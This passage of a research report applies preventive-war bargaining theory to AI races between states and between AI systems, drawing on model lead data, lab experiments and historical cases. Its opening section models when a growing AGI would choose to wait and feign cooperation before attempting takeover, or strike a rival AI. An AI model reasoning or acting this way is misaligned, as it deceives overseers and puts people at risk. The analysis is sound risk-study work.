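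A takeover in this model always succeeds and always involves the same losses, so the AGI either attacks at once or never does. A growing AGI may instead do better to wait and attack later. When an attempt can fail, and deletion after failure is the only downside, the AGI needs about a 51 per cent chance of success before it will attack. With a 60 per cent chance now, it should still wait if one more period would raise that above about 60.2 per cent. Even a slowly improving AGI could therefore have reason to cooperate for now, so people could not conclude from its cooperation that it was safe.

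The same calculation could apply to two AIs if the risk of shutdown is replaced with the risk that one deletes the other. The risk of deletion rises over time for the slower-growing AI, which gives it more reason to attack early.

### Threatening sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another with the threat of sabotage. If one state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project, so no state should expect to succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would start with milder disruption and escalate if the project continued. The main warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without human involvement.

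*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes sabotaging a rival's AI programme as preemption rather than retaliation. In this report's terms, such sabotage would usually be preventive.

A slower state that can disrupt a rival's AI project has an alternative to war. It can wait if it is confident that it could stop a bid for dominance later. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that talks, inspections and gradual escalation would make the threat of disruption clearer and reduce the risk of a mistaken attack. They add that a state such as Russia, with a weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

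Whether the threat of sabotage deters the faster state depends on how much sabotage would harm it. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to that state and stopping its project voluntarily is worth 40. If sabotage would only end the project, leaving the state with the same 40, then continuing with an 80 per cent chance of sabotage has an expected value of 52, so the threat fails. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised this objection. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the state to spend heavily on protection, and that carrying on would expose its intentions.

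Suppose a faster-growing state would gain 100 from completing its AI project, 40 from stopping and 20 if a rival sabotaged it. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of success, continuing is worth 36 on average, so the state should stop. The threat of sabotage deters it only while that chance is above 75 per cent. A faster-growing state will probably improve its defences, and if the chance is about to fall to 70 per cent, the slower state will soon lose its deterrent and has a reason to sabotage the project now. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the pursuit of a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act before it is too late. Their proposal can reduce a slower state's incentive to strike early if its ability to disrupt its rival will last, but increases that incentive if the ability is fading.

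Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a serious escalation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr wants states to disperse and protect their AI infrastructure. He argues that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on each side's readiness to strike first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour making AI infrastructure more resilient, rather than trying to win or slow the race. Good protection makes an early strike less likely to succeed, but a slower state may want to strike before the protection is in place.

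Mazarr also doubts that the threat is believable. In his view, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither would know exactly when to attack. He fears a "hair-trigger" standoff in which each side watches the other's progress for signs of danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more open to carefully designed deterrence but warn that it would become dangerously unstable if physical attack were the only remaining threat.

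Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would leave no single moment when a state had to attack or lose. But Krainin showed that slow shifts in power can also cause war if they last long enough. Uneven progress could do more to discourage an attack, because a state that was behind overall might still be ahead in something important.

Deterring an AI would be harder still. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions, legal penalties and even force may not deter an uncontrolled AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. Such an AI might still weigh gains against losses, but people would need to threaten something it could not easily replace. A rival AI might make a more serious threat, especially if it could find and delete the first AI's copies.

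### Whether governments would really attack

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Attacking data centres might do more damage, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless.

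The less a government believes that AI will let its rival dominate it, the less risk of nuclear war it should accept to stop the rival's programme. Suppose it values its present position at 100, and both nuclear war and domination by its rival at 0. If an attack would certainly stop the programme, it is worthwhile only when the chance that it leads to nuclear war is lower than the chance of domination without it. A government that sees a 10 per cent chance of domination should therefore attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below 10 per cent. If the attack has only an even chance of stopping the programme, that limit falls to about 5 per cent.

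This protection could disappear quickly. Clear evidence that a rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves might raise a state's estimate of its chance of being dominated from 10 to 60 per cent, and a much larger risk of nuclear war would then seem acceptable to it. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They add that an AI race could worsen tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

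Governments may also disagree about how close the danger is. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, observes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts persist, China may feel less pressure to attack, even if it is well informed about American projects.

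Disbelief in powerful AI and fear of nuclear retaliation would do little to restrain one AI from attacking another. A system that plans strategically is unlikely to dismiss powerful AI as science fiction, and its target would probably have no nuclear weapons of its own. Rendall and colleagues also think that people and an AI that is not yet superintelligent would each have an incentive to strike first.

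### Reassurance from the leader

A leading state could also reduce its rivals' fear of domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* breaks that fear into three beliefs: that AI can give one state a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will obtain it, and that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If a rival thinks the first is 50 per cent likely, and each of the others is 50 per cent likely given the ones before, it would put the chance of domination at 12.5 per cent. If the United States persuaded the rival that the third was only 25 per cent likely, that chance would fall to about 6 per cent, which could be enough to prevent an attack even though some doubt remained.

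Proposed measures to reassure rivals include public commitments, rules that require American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and hardware that keeps AIs from having certain capabilities. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China also promise not to attack each other's AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja are sceptical of reassurance and argue that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

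Promises of restraint face the commitment problem because the leader would gain more by breaking them once it was dominant. American voters might not punish their government for breaking its word to an adversary, and a financial penalty that seems large today might seem trivial after AI had greatly increased economic growth.

The leader's intentions could change too. A new government might abandon its predecessor's promises, or the same officials might become more aggressive once domination became possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival. These would be more convincing than promises, but some depend on technology that does not yet exist.

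A laggard that is growing faster than the leader can expect to catch up, so the leader's reassurance need not last forever. A slower-growing laggard expects the gap to keep widening, so it would need a guarantee that still held when the leader had much more power and less to fear from breaking it.

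## Whether leads between AI systems widen or close

How much a system loses by waiting depends on whether the gap between it and its rival will grow, shrink or reverse. If both systems grow exponentially at the same rate, a leader that is twice as capable today will still be twice as capable in ten years. Under diffusion, the follower copies the leader's methods or hires its staff, and the ratio of their capabilities falls towards 1.

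Under self-accelerating growth, each improvement speeds up the next, so a leader's relative advantage can grow even if the follower stays the same amount of time behind. Suppose capability equals 1 divided by the time remaining before growth becomes infinite. No real system would reach that point, but the formula is a fair sketch of the approach to it. If the follower is always 0.1 units of time behind, the leader is 1.1 times as capable as the follower when the leader has 1 unit left, and 11 times as capable when it has 0.01 left.

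| Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's | At first | Later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exponential growth (today, after 5 years, after 10 years) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Diffusion that halves the gap, on a logarithmic scale, every 5 years (same dates) | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Self-accelerating growth, follower 0.1 behind (leader has 1, 0.1 and 0.01 left) | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |

If each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability, the follower's chance in the bottom row falls from 48 to 33 to 8 per cent, so it should attack early if it attacks at all. In the diffusion row, the follower's chance rises from 33 to 46 per cent, so waiting lowers the leader's chance. But a follower that only copies cannot overtake the leader, whose chance never drops below 50 per cent, so a rival with a faster method of its own is a greater threat to the leader.

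Bostrom's two projects start six months apart and follow the self-accelerating pattern. The six-month lead is decisive because the last stretch, from the crossover to strong superintelligence, takes only three months. If that stretch took three years, the rival would be two and a half years into it when the leader finished. Whether a lead is long or short therefore depends on how long the fastest growth lasts.

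### Temporary and self-reinforcing leads

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, offers a way to tell a temporary first-mover gain from a lead that reinforces itself. The model contains two economies. It tracks x, the gap in the quality of their AI, and z, the gap in how widely they use it, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

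Change in x = βz − ax

Change in z = ρx − bz

The rates a and b are how fast the gaps in technology and use would close if neither gap affected the other, as knowledge spreads and the leader's markets fill up. β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, by supplying data and experience, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens use. The gaps close if ab is greater than βρ and grow if it is smaller.

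Suppose that the two gaps start out equal and that a and b are both 0.14, so that each gap would halve in about five years if the other did not affect it. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps take about 17 years to halve. If β and ρ are both 0.2, the gaps double in under 12 years, and a leader whose technology was 1.5 times as good as its rival's ends up with technology 2.25 times as good. Knowledge spreads equally fast in both cases, so evidence that rivals copy each other is not enough to show that they will draw level.

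Sytsma finds other routes to a lasting lead. In an intelligence explosion, better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI, so *a* is negative. A shortage of chips slows the leader at first, but the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware than its rival can afford. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, a post in the AI newsletter Interconnects, suggests that companies with closed models may pull ahead by training them directly on feedback from users, which could be an early case of the loop between use and quality.

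In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gets much better results by acting while the gap is small. It can delay or prevent a lead that comes from accumulated investment, but it has little influence over an intelligence explosion that has already begun. The model includes only economic policies, not attacks. Sabotage would probably also work better early, and a follower that believed ordinary policies no longer worked might consider it more seriously.

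The model also assumes that AI can do all human work and that people keep control of it. Its gaps can grow without limit because the rates stay constant. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would settle at a very large size. That would not reassure a follower much, since the simulations already include hundredfold differences in income.

### How far behind the followers are

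Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found the first day that a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

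Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Over the next 29 days it grew by 29 days, although Kimi had not changed. A lag of this kind rises by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so it reflects release dates as well as growth. On the day of release, the lags were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. These figures show no steady trend.

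The research group Epoch AI once put the average lag on its capability index at three months, or about 7 points. Its figure for the period since January 2026 was four months, or 8 points. If the gap on this index is widening, it is widening slowly.

A follower can catch up with one generation of models and still be behind the next. On a composite score from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the open model DeepSeek V3 nearly matched the closed GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. According to Epoch AI, better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability several-fold each year, though the estimates are very uncertain. If the computing power needed falls by two-thirds each year, a developer with a ninth of the leader's computing power can reach the leader's present level in two years. But the leader can use the better methods too, so the follower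 will still be two years behind.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin forecast that an open model would catch up with the frontier on that date. On that same day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

The choice of test makes a large difference:

- Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index. Three leading closed models scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58.
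- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figures may be closer to the truth.

Cybersecurity skill is more relevant to a conflict between AIs than general ability is. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. These are separate analyses, so they do not show that the gap widened again during the year.

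### Overtaking among the leading companies

The leading companies have changed places. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024 and still updated, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) traced each company's best models on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI roughly doubled its rate of improvement in 2024 and overtook its rivals. Anthropic's rate did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then overtook OpenAI to take the lead.

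Anyone projecting from the growth rates of early 2025 would have expected Anthropic to fall further behind. In nostalgebraist's view, both companies may have gained from the same advance, large-scale training of models to reason, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, methods for growing faster can spread between rivals like other knowledge. A slower-growing system that expects this has a good reason not to risk an early attack.

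Revenue has also grown unequally. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put OpenAI's growth at threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic's revenue would roughly triple each year relative to OpenAI's, and Anthropic could spend the money on computing power, as in Sytsma's reinvestment loop. But Todd asks whether Anthropic's growth will slow to OpenAI's rate once it has no more market share to take.

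### Whether growth is accelerating itself

Self-accelerating growth requires AI to speed up its own development. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from below 1 per cent in February.

Between August and October 2026, the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Including other companies' models lowered the main estimate to 1.4 times.

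A doubling could be a single step or the first of a series. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes the series as a loop in which better AI does more research, which adds to the total research effort and produces still better AI. The loop accelerates only if it is strong enough at every stage. Davidson thinks METR's findings make acceleration moderately more likely, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic and OpenAI each sped up once, at different times, so progress in the best available models has not sped up twice.

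If growth did follow the self-accelerating formula, a constant three-month lag would produce a widening gap in capability. The leader would be 1.1 times as capable as the follower with 30 months remaining, twice as capable with three months remaining, and 11 times as capable with nine days remaining. A follower that had seen a steady lag for years could therefore have only weeks to react.

The most striking sign of acceleration is in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

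gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. The rapid fall would then be a period of catching up, and it would end.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), describes the opposite mismatch, in which OpenAI's loss has broken with its earlier trend but two indices of capability have not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A rival that tracked OpenAI by its loss would have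 wrongly concluded that it had barely grown before 2026 and then suddenly leapt ahead.

Epoch AI tested four measures of capability for acceleration and found it in three, around the time that reasoning models arrived. A straight line best fitted the fourth, which used coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools. Leads between systems may therefore be widening in some abilities but not in others.

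### From a gap in months to a chance of winning

These figures compare products. A released model's weights stay fixed, and its successor is a different system that may have different goals. The slower grower in the data is therefore a company or group of companies, not an AI whose own odds are declining. The outcome of a fight would also depend on how many copies each side could run, what they could access and how well they could defend themselves, which benchmark scores don't measure.

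Converting a lead in months into a chance of winning requires two more assumptions, about how fast capability grows and how strongly an advantage in capability affects who wins. If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.19 times as capable. Its chance of winning is 54 per cent if the odds follow the ratio of capabilities and 63 per cent if they follow the cube of that ratio. If capability grows tenfold every year, the same lead gives chances of 64 and 85 per cent respectively. Nobody has measured either quantity for a conflict between AIs.

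Comparing only released models can understate the gap. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores earlier with private models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes charts from Anthropic that include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. If closed companies finished their models three months before release and open developers released theirs at once, a measured lag of three months would mean an actual lag of six. The measured lag would be about right if both held their models back for the same length of time.

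### Not knowing how fast a rival is growing

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their growth hard to observe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), acknowledging that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but judging that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

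Kaplan (2026) replied 12 days later with Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so they can't tell from the curves which company is ahead.

Estimates of computing power can also be wrong. In the article from 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that people often overestimate how much computing its models need. Better tests might help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

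Uncertainty about growth can restrain a system that expects to learn more by waiting. Suppose that total victory is worth 1 to system A, peace is worth 0.5, and A has a 60 per cent chance of winning today. If A knows that its chance will fall to 55 per cent next year, it should attack now. Suppose instead that A does not know which side is growing faster, and that next year its chance is equally likely to be 80 or 30 per cent. The average is still 55 per cent, but A can wait, then attack if its chance turns out to be 80 per cent and accept peace if it is 30. Waiting is worth 0.65 on average, more than the 0.6 from attacking today.

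Uncertainty restrains A only if A can accept the bad result and its rival does not attack in the meantime. If peace with a stronger rival is worth just 0.1, A will prefer to fight even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. Waiting is then worth 0.55, so A should attack today. In this example, A should wait only if peace with a stronger rival is worth more than 0.4.

Uncertainty can also provoke an attack that a better-informed system would not make. Suppose system A expects to fight its rival eventually. If the rival keeps growing steadily, A's chance of winning will rise from 60 per cent now to 63 per cent next year, so A should wait. But the rival may be entering self-accelerating growth, which would cut A's chance to 5 per cent. If A thinks this is more than about 5 per cent likely, it should attack now. A may therefore attack even when it thinks it is probably growing faster than its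 rival, because waiting would gain it at most 3 percentage points and could lose it 55.

A rival that accepted gw's explanation of OpenAI's loss record would expect the rapid improvement to end and could wait, while one that saw the start of self-accelerating growth would think it had little time left. Publishing an accurate curve does not show which explanation is right, because they differ over the cause of the acceleration, and evidence about causes is what a company is most reluctant to share with its competitors.

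## Evidence from people: bargaining experiments and the history of states

Growth rates show how quickly an AI's position could worsen, but not whether a decision-maker in that position would attack. The direct evidence on that comes from studies of people. Experimenters have paid students to play games in which one side knows it will soon be weaker, and historians have studied governments that believed they would soon be weaker.

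### Players who know they will be weaker

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had 72 students play Fearon's bargaining game. In each period, a rising player proposes how to divide one point, worth a dollar, and a declining player accepts or fights. A fight costs each player 0.2 points, and the winner takes the whole point in that period and every later one. The declining player has a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first period and a 30 per cent chance after that. The chance of the game continuing after each period was 70 per cent for half of the students and 30 per cent for the other half.

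In the longer game, which lasts 3.3 periods on average, fighting at once is worth 2.13 points to the declining player. The best credible peace deal is worth only 1.56, so that player should reject every first offer. In the shorter game, which lasts 1.4 periods on average, a first offer of 0.73 should be enough to prevent a fight.

Once the students had some experience, declining players rejected 63 per cent of first offers in the longer game and 51 per cent in the shorter one. The difference was only marginally significant, and it was absent in the first half of the experiment. But rising players in the shorter game offered only 0.63 on average, so many of the rejections in that game made sense. When the offer was at least 0.7, declining players rejected 61 per cent in the longer game and 35 per cent in the shorter one. The longer game led to more rejections, as Fearon's model predicts, but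 the effect was much smaller than predicted.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested the same idea with 470 students in China. The game has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. Only the declining player can start a fight, so it need not fear a first strike by its rival. In the basic version, a fight costs each player 5 tokens and the winner takes all 20. The declining player's chance of winning is 80 per cent in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second. Attacking in the first stage is worth 11 tokens on average. The rising player can hand over at most 10 in that stage and has no reason to give anything later, so the declining player should always attack. Declining players attacked 56.6 per cent of the time.

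The other versions changed one feature each:

| Version of the game | Expected value of attacking at once | Most the rising player can credibly give | Predicted attacks | Actual attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11 | 10 | 100% | 56.6% |
| Declining player starts at 70%, not 80% | 9 | 10 | 0% | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promises are binding | 11 | 20 | 0% | 44.3% |
| Players can chat first | 11 | 10 | 100% | 28.9% |
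| Same partner for all 20 rounds | 11 | 10 | 100% | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs each player 9 | 7 | 10 | 0% | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs each player 1 | 15 | 10 | 100% | 71.8% |

In the first two rows, a single token on either side changes the prediction from certain war to certain peace. A token was worth about three US cents, so many students unsurprisingly ignored the difference. They responded more to larger incentives. When fighting cost 9 tokens, attacks had almost disappeared by the later rounds.

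Two minutes of free conversation halved the attack rate, although neither player could force the other to keep a promise. Many pairs seem to have agreed on an equal split, often with 5 tokens in each stage. This required the declining player to trust a rival who would soon be able to keep everything. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 66 per cent of the time without conversation and 31 per cent of the time with it. Simply announcing the second-stage offer had no effect.

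Binding promises helped less than the theory predicts, partly because rising players offered less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42 per cent of cases. Even when they offered enough, the declining player attacked 32 per cent of the time.

Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, fixed the payoffs from war so that fighting involved no gamble. Two players divided 10 points. War in the first stage left each with 3, while war in the second left the rising player with 5 and the declining player with 1. War was much more common when the rising player could raise its demand later than when it had to keep its first one. Hiding each player's cost of war from the other made surprisingly little difference.

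In the newest of these experiments, *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025), 296 students played for 21 periods, during which one player's strength rose from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other's fell by the same amount. Either could challenge the other for a larger share of that period's prize. Pairs clashed in 73.7 per cent of periods when the prize was shrinking, 67.8 per cent when it was constant and 58.4 per cent when it was growing. The predicted rate for selfish players was 76.2 per cent in all three cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that strong players hold back when the prize is growing because they hope their rivals will return the favour later, when more is at stake.

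A challenge in this game does not stop the shift in power, so it is more like a raid than a preventive attack. A player can also hope for a returned favour only if both players survive, which rival AIs could not count on.

In all four experiments, the declining player started out stronger than the other player or equal to it. The results are therefore evidence about the slower-growing leader. They do not show what people would do if they started behind and fell further behind, which is the position of titotal's desperate AI.

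### Which side starts the war

Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the rising or the declining state is the usual attacker. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski proposed what became power transition theory. He argued that peace is safest when one state is far stronger than the rest, and that the danger comes when a dissatisfied challenger draws close to it. In his account the challenger attacks, whereas in the theory of preventive war the attack comes from the state being overtaken.

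*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites Organski's later observation that the weaker side started almost all of the major wars of the twentieth century. Standard bargaining models have trouble explaining this, because in them a rising state gains by waiting. Monteiro and Debs answer that a dominant state may be able to hold back a challenger's growth, for instance by restricting its access to raw materials or taxing its trade. The dominant state cannot credibly promise to stop, so the challenger invests less than it otherwise would. War becomes possible when the two sides would lose less by fighting than from the challenger's reduced growth.

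For example, suppose production in the second of two periods would be worth 10 without restrictions and 6 with them, and the second period counts 90 per cent as much as the first. The restrictions then waste 3.6. In the model, war follows if fighting costs the two sides together less than about 1.9 in each period. A challenger that is growing despite the restrictions may still attack, because victory would let it grow faster.

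Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 fits both theories. Japan had been rising for decades, but it was still much weaker than the United States and depended on imported oil. When the United States cut off its supply, Japan's leaders could expect their relative power to fall quickly. Quek compared records of their deliberations before and after the embargo and found that they soon came to actively favor war. Because the embargo put a state that was already behind into decline, this is one of the closest historical parallels to a slower-growing laggard. An AI that relied on a stronger rival for chips or electricity could suddenly find itself in the same position if the rival cut off its supply.

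### Germany's fear of Russia before 1914

Before the First World War, Germany was catching up with Britain, but its leaders feared that Russia would outgrow it. Russia had a far larger population and was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905. In 1914 it adopted an arms programme that would greatly enlarge its army by 1917. New railways, built with French loans, would bring Russian troops to the German border sooner. German war plans depended on defeating France before Russia was ready.

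There is good evidence that German leaders had a preventive motive for war in 1914. That spring, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and urged him to bring about a war while Germany could still win it. In July, Jagow wrote to the German ambassador in London that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany with its greater numbers. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later conceded in private that the war had been preventive in a certain sense.

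But Jagow recalled that he had turned Moltke down. In his July letter, he wrote that he did not want a preventive war, only that Germany should not shrink from a fight if one came. German leaders supported Austria-Hungary against Serbia partly to save their only reliable ally, and some hoped Russia would stay out. Once Russia began to mobilise, they also had a preemptive reason to move quickly.

Germany had also passed up a better opportunity to attack in 1905, when Russia was weak from defeat and revolution. Bismarck, the chancellor until 1890, had described preventive war as "like suicide for fear of death" (quoted in Tingley). The missed chance does not rule out a preventive motive in 1914, when the deadline was much closer. But Germany had feared Russia for years without going to war over it. That fear probably made German leaders more willing to take risks in a crisis that began for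 other reasons.

### Israel's strike on Iraq's reactor

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel was the stronger side, and most outside experts believed it already had nuclear weapons. Iraq was not about to attack Israel. Menachem Begin's government argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs, and that bombing the reactor once it was running would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel therefore faced a deadline, and it attacked shortly before the reactor was due to start.

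This looks like a clear case of a leading state striking to prevent a sudden loss of its advantage. The main reason for doubt is that Israel held an election three weeks later, which Begin narrowly won, and his opponents accused him of timing the raid to gain votes. The election may have affected the date, but his cabinet had already approved an attack in principle the previous autumn, after long preparation.

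Israel may have overestimated the danger. International inspectors and French technicians had access to the site, and several later studies judged the reactor poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that the raid pushed Iraq's leaders into a secret and much more determined weapons programme. The raid destroyed the reactor but not Iraq's ability to compete, and it may have sped up the growth Israel feared.

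Israel also lost little in the attack. All its aircraft returned, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, was in no position to retaliate. In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, participants likewise attacked more often when fighting cost less.

### How often shifting power leads to war

The best-known figure comes from Graham Allison, who examined 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and counted 12 wars. That 75 per cent rate is not the chance that a shift in power will cause a war, because Allison chose cases of serious rivalry between leading powers, and rivalries that end in war are easier to notice and remember. If the list left out 30 comparable but peaceful shifts, the true rate would be 26 per cent. *The War Ledger* (1980), by Organski and Jacek Kugler, found war in about half of the cases in which one of the strongest states overtook another.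 Their sample was also small, and the two world wars accounted for several of the cases.

Quek examined every international war in East Asia during the twentieth century and found support for the commitment problem as a cause. This helps explain why those wars happened, but because the study includes only wars, it cannot show how often similar shifts in power ended without one.

Many shifts in power between states have passed without war. The United States overtook Britain around 1900, and the two became allies. The Soviet Union lost ground rapidly in the 1980s and did not attack. The United States was the only nuclear power between 1945 and 1949, and it let the Soviet Union build a bomb. Officials in Washington considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China tested its first weapon in 1964 without interference. The last two cases are especially informative because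 the coming shift was large and the stronger side could foresee it.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro offer one explanation for the peaceful cases. According to the abstract of their article in Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, economic growth rarely causes a large, rapid shift in power, and most such shifts happen because a state decides to invest in its military. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Japan and West Germany, whose economies grew quickly relative to the American one in the 1980s. Neither built a powerful military to match, and the United States never treated their growth as a threat to its security.

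If a shift in power results from a state's own choice, its rival may be able to deter it. A nuclear programme, for example, takes years to produce a weapon. A stronger rival that can see the programme will attack before it is finished, so the weaker state does not begin. Debs and Monteiro conclude that war requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. Suppose a weaker state would gain 20 from a finished weapon and lose 50 if its rival discovered the programme and attacked. It should start the programme only if the chance of discovery is below about 29 per cent.

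Uncertainty can also lead a state to attack another that is not building weapons. Kocher describes how Debs and Monteiro apply this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the United States went to war over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. Some of Kocher's readers objected that the Bush administration was not uncertain, but they disagreed about what it had believed. The theory is hard to test because it depends on what leaders privately thought.

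Nor does the rarity of rapid shifts settle the matter, given Krainin's result on slow ones.

### From people and states to AI systems

AI systems lack some of the protections that Debs and Monteiro describe. An economy that grows by 6 per cent a year takes 18 years to double in size relative to one that grows by 2 per cent. For AIs that improve by 60 and 10 per cent a year, as in the opening example, the same relative doubling takes less than two years. Japan and West Germany could grow rich without arming, but the abilities that make an AI commercially useful, such as writing software, may also make it better at attacking computer systems. A rival could see a new data centre in satellite images, but it could easily miss a better training method.

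An AI's growth may not be its own choice. A state can abandon a weapons programme if its rival threatens to attack, but an AI whose developer decides how to train it cannot choose to stop growing. A threat against the AI would therefore deter further growth only if it influenced the developer.

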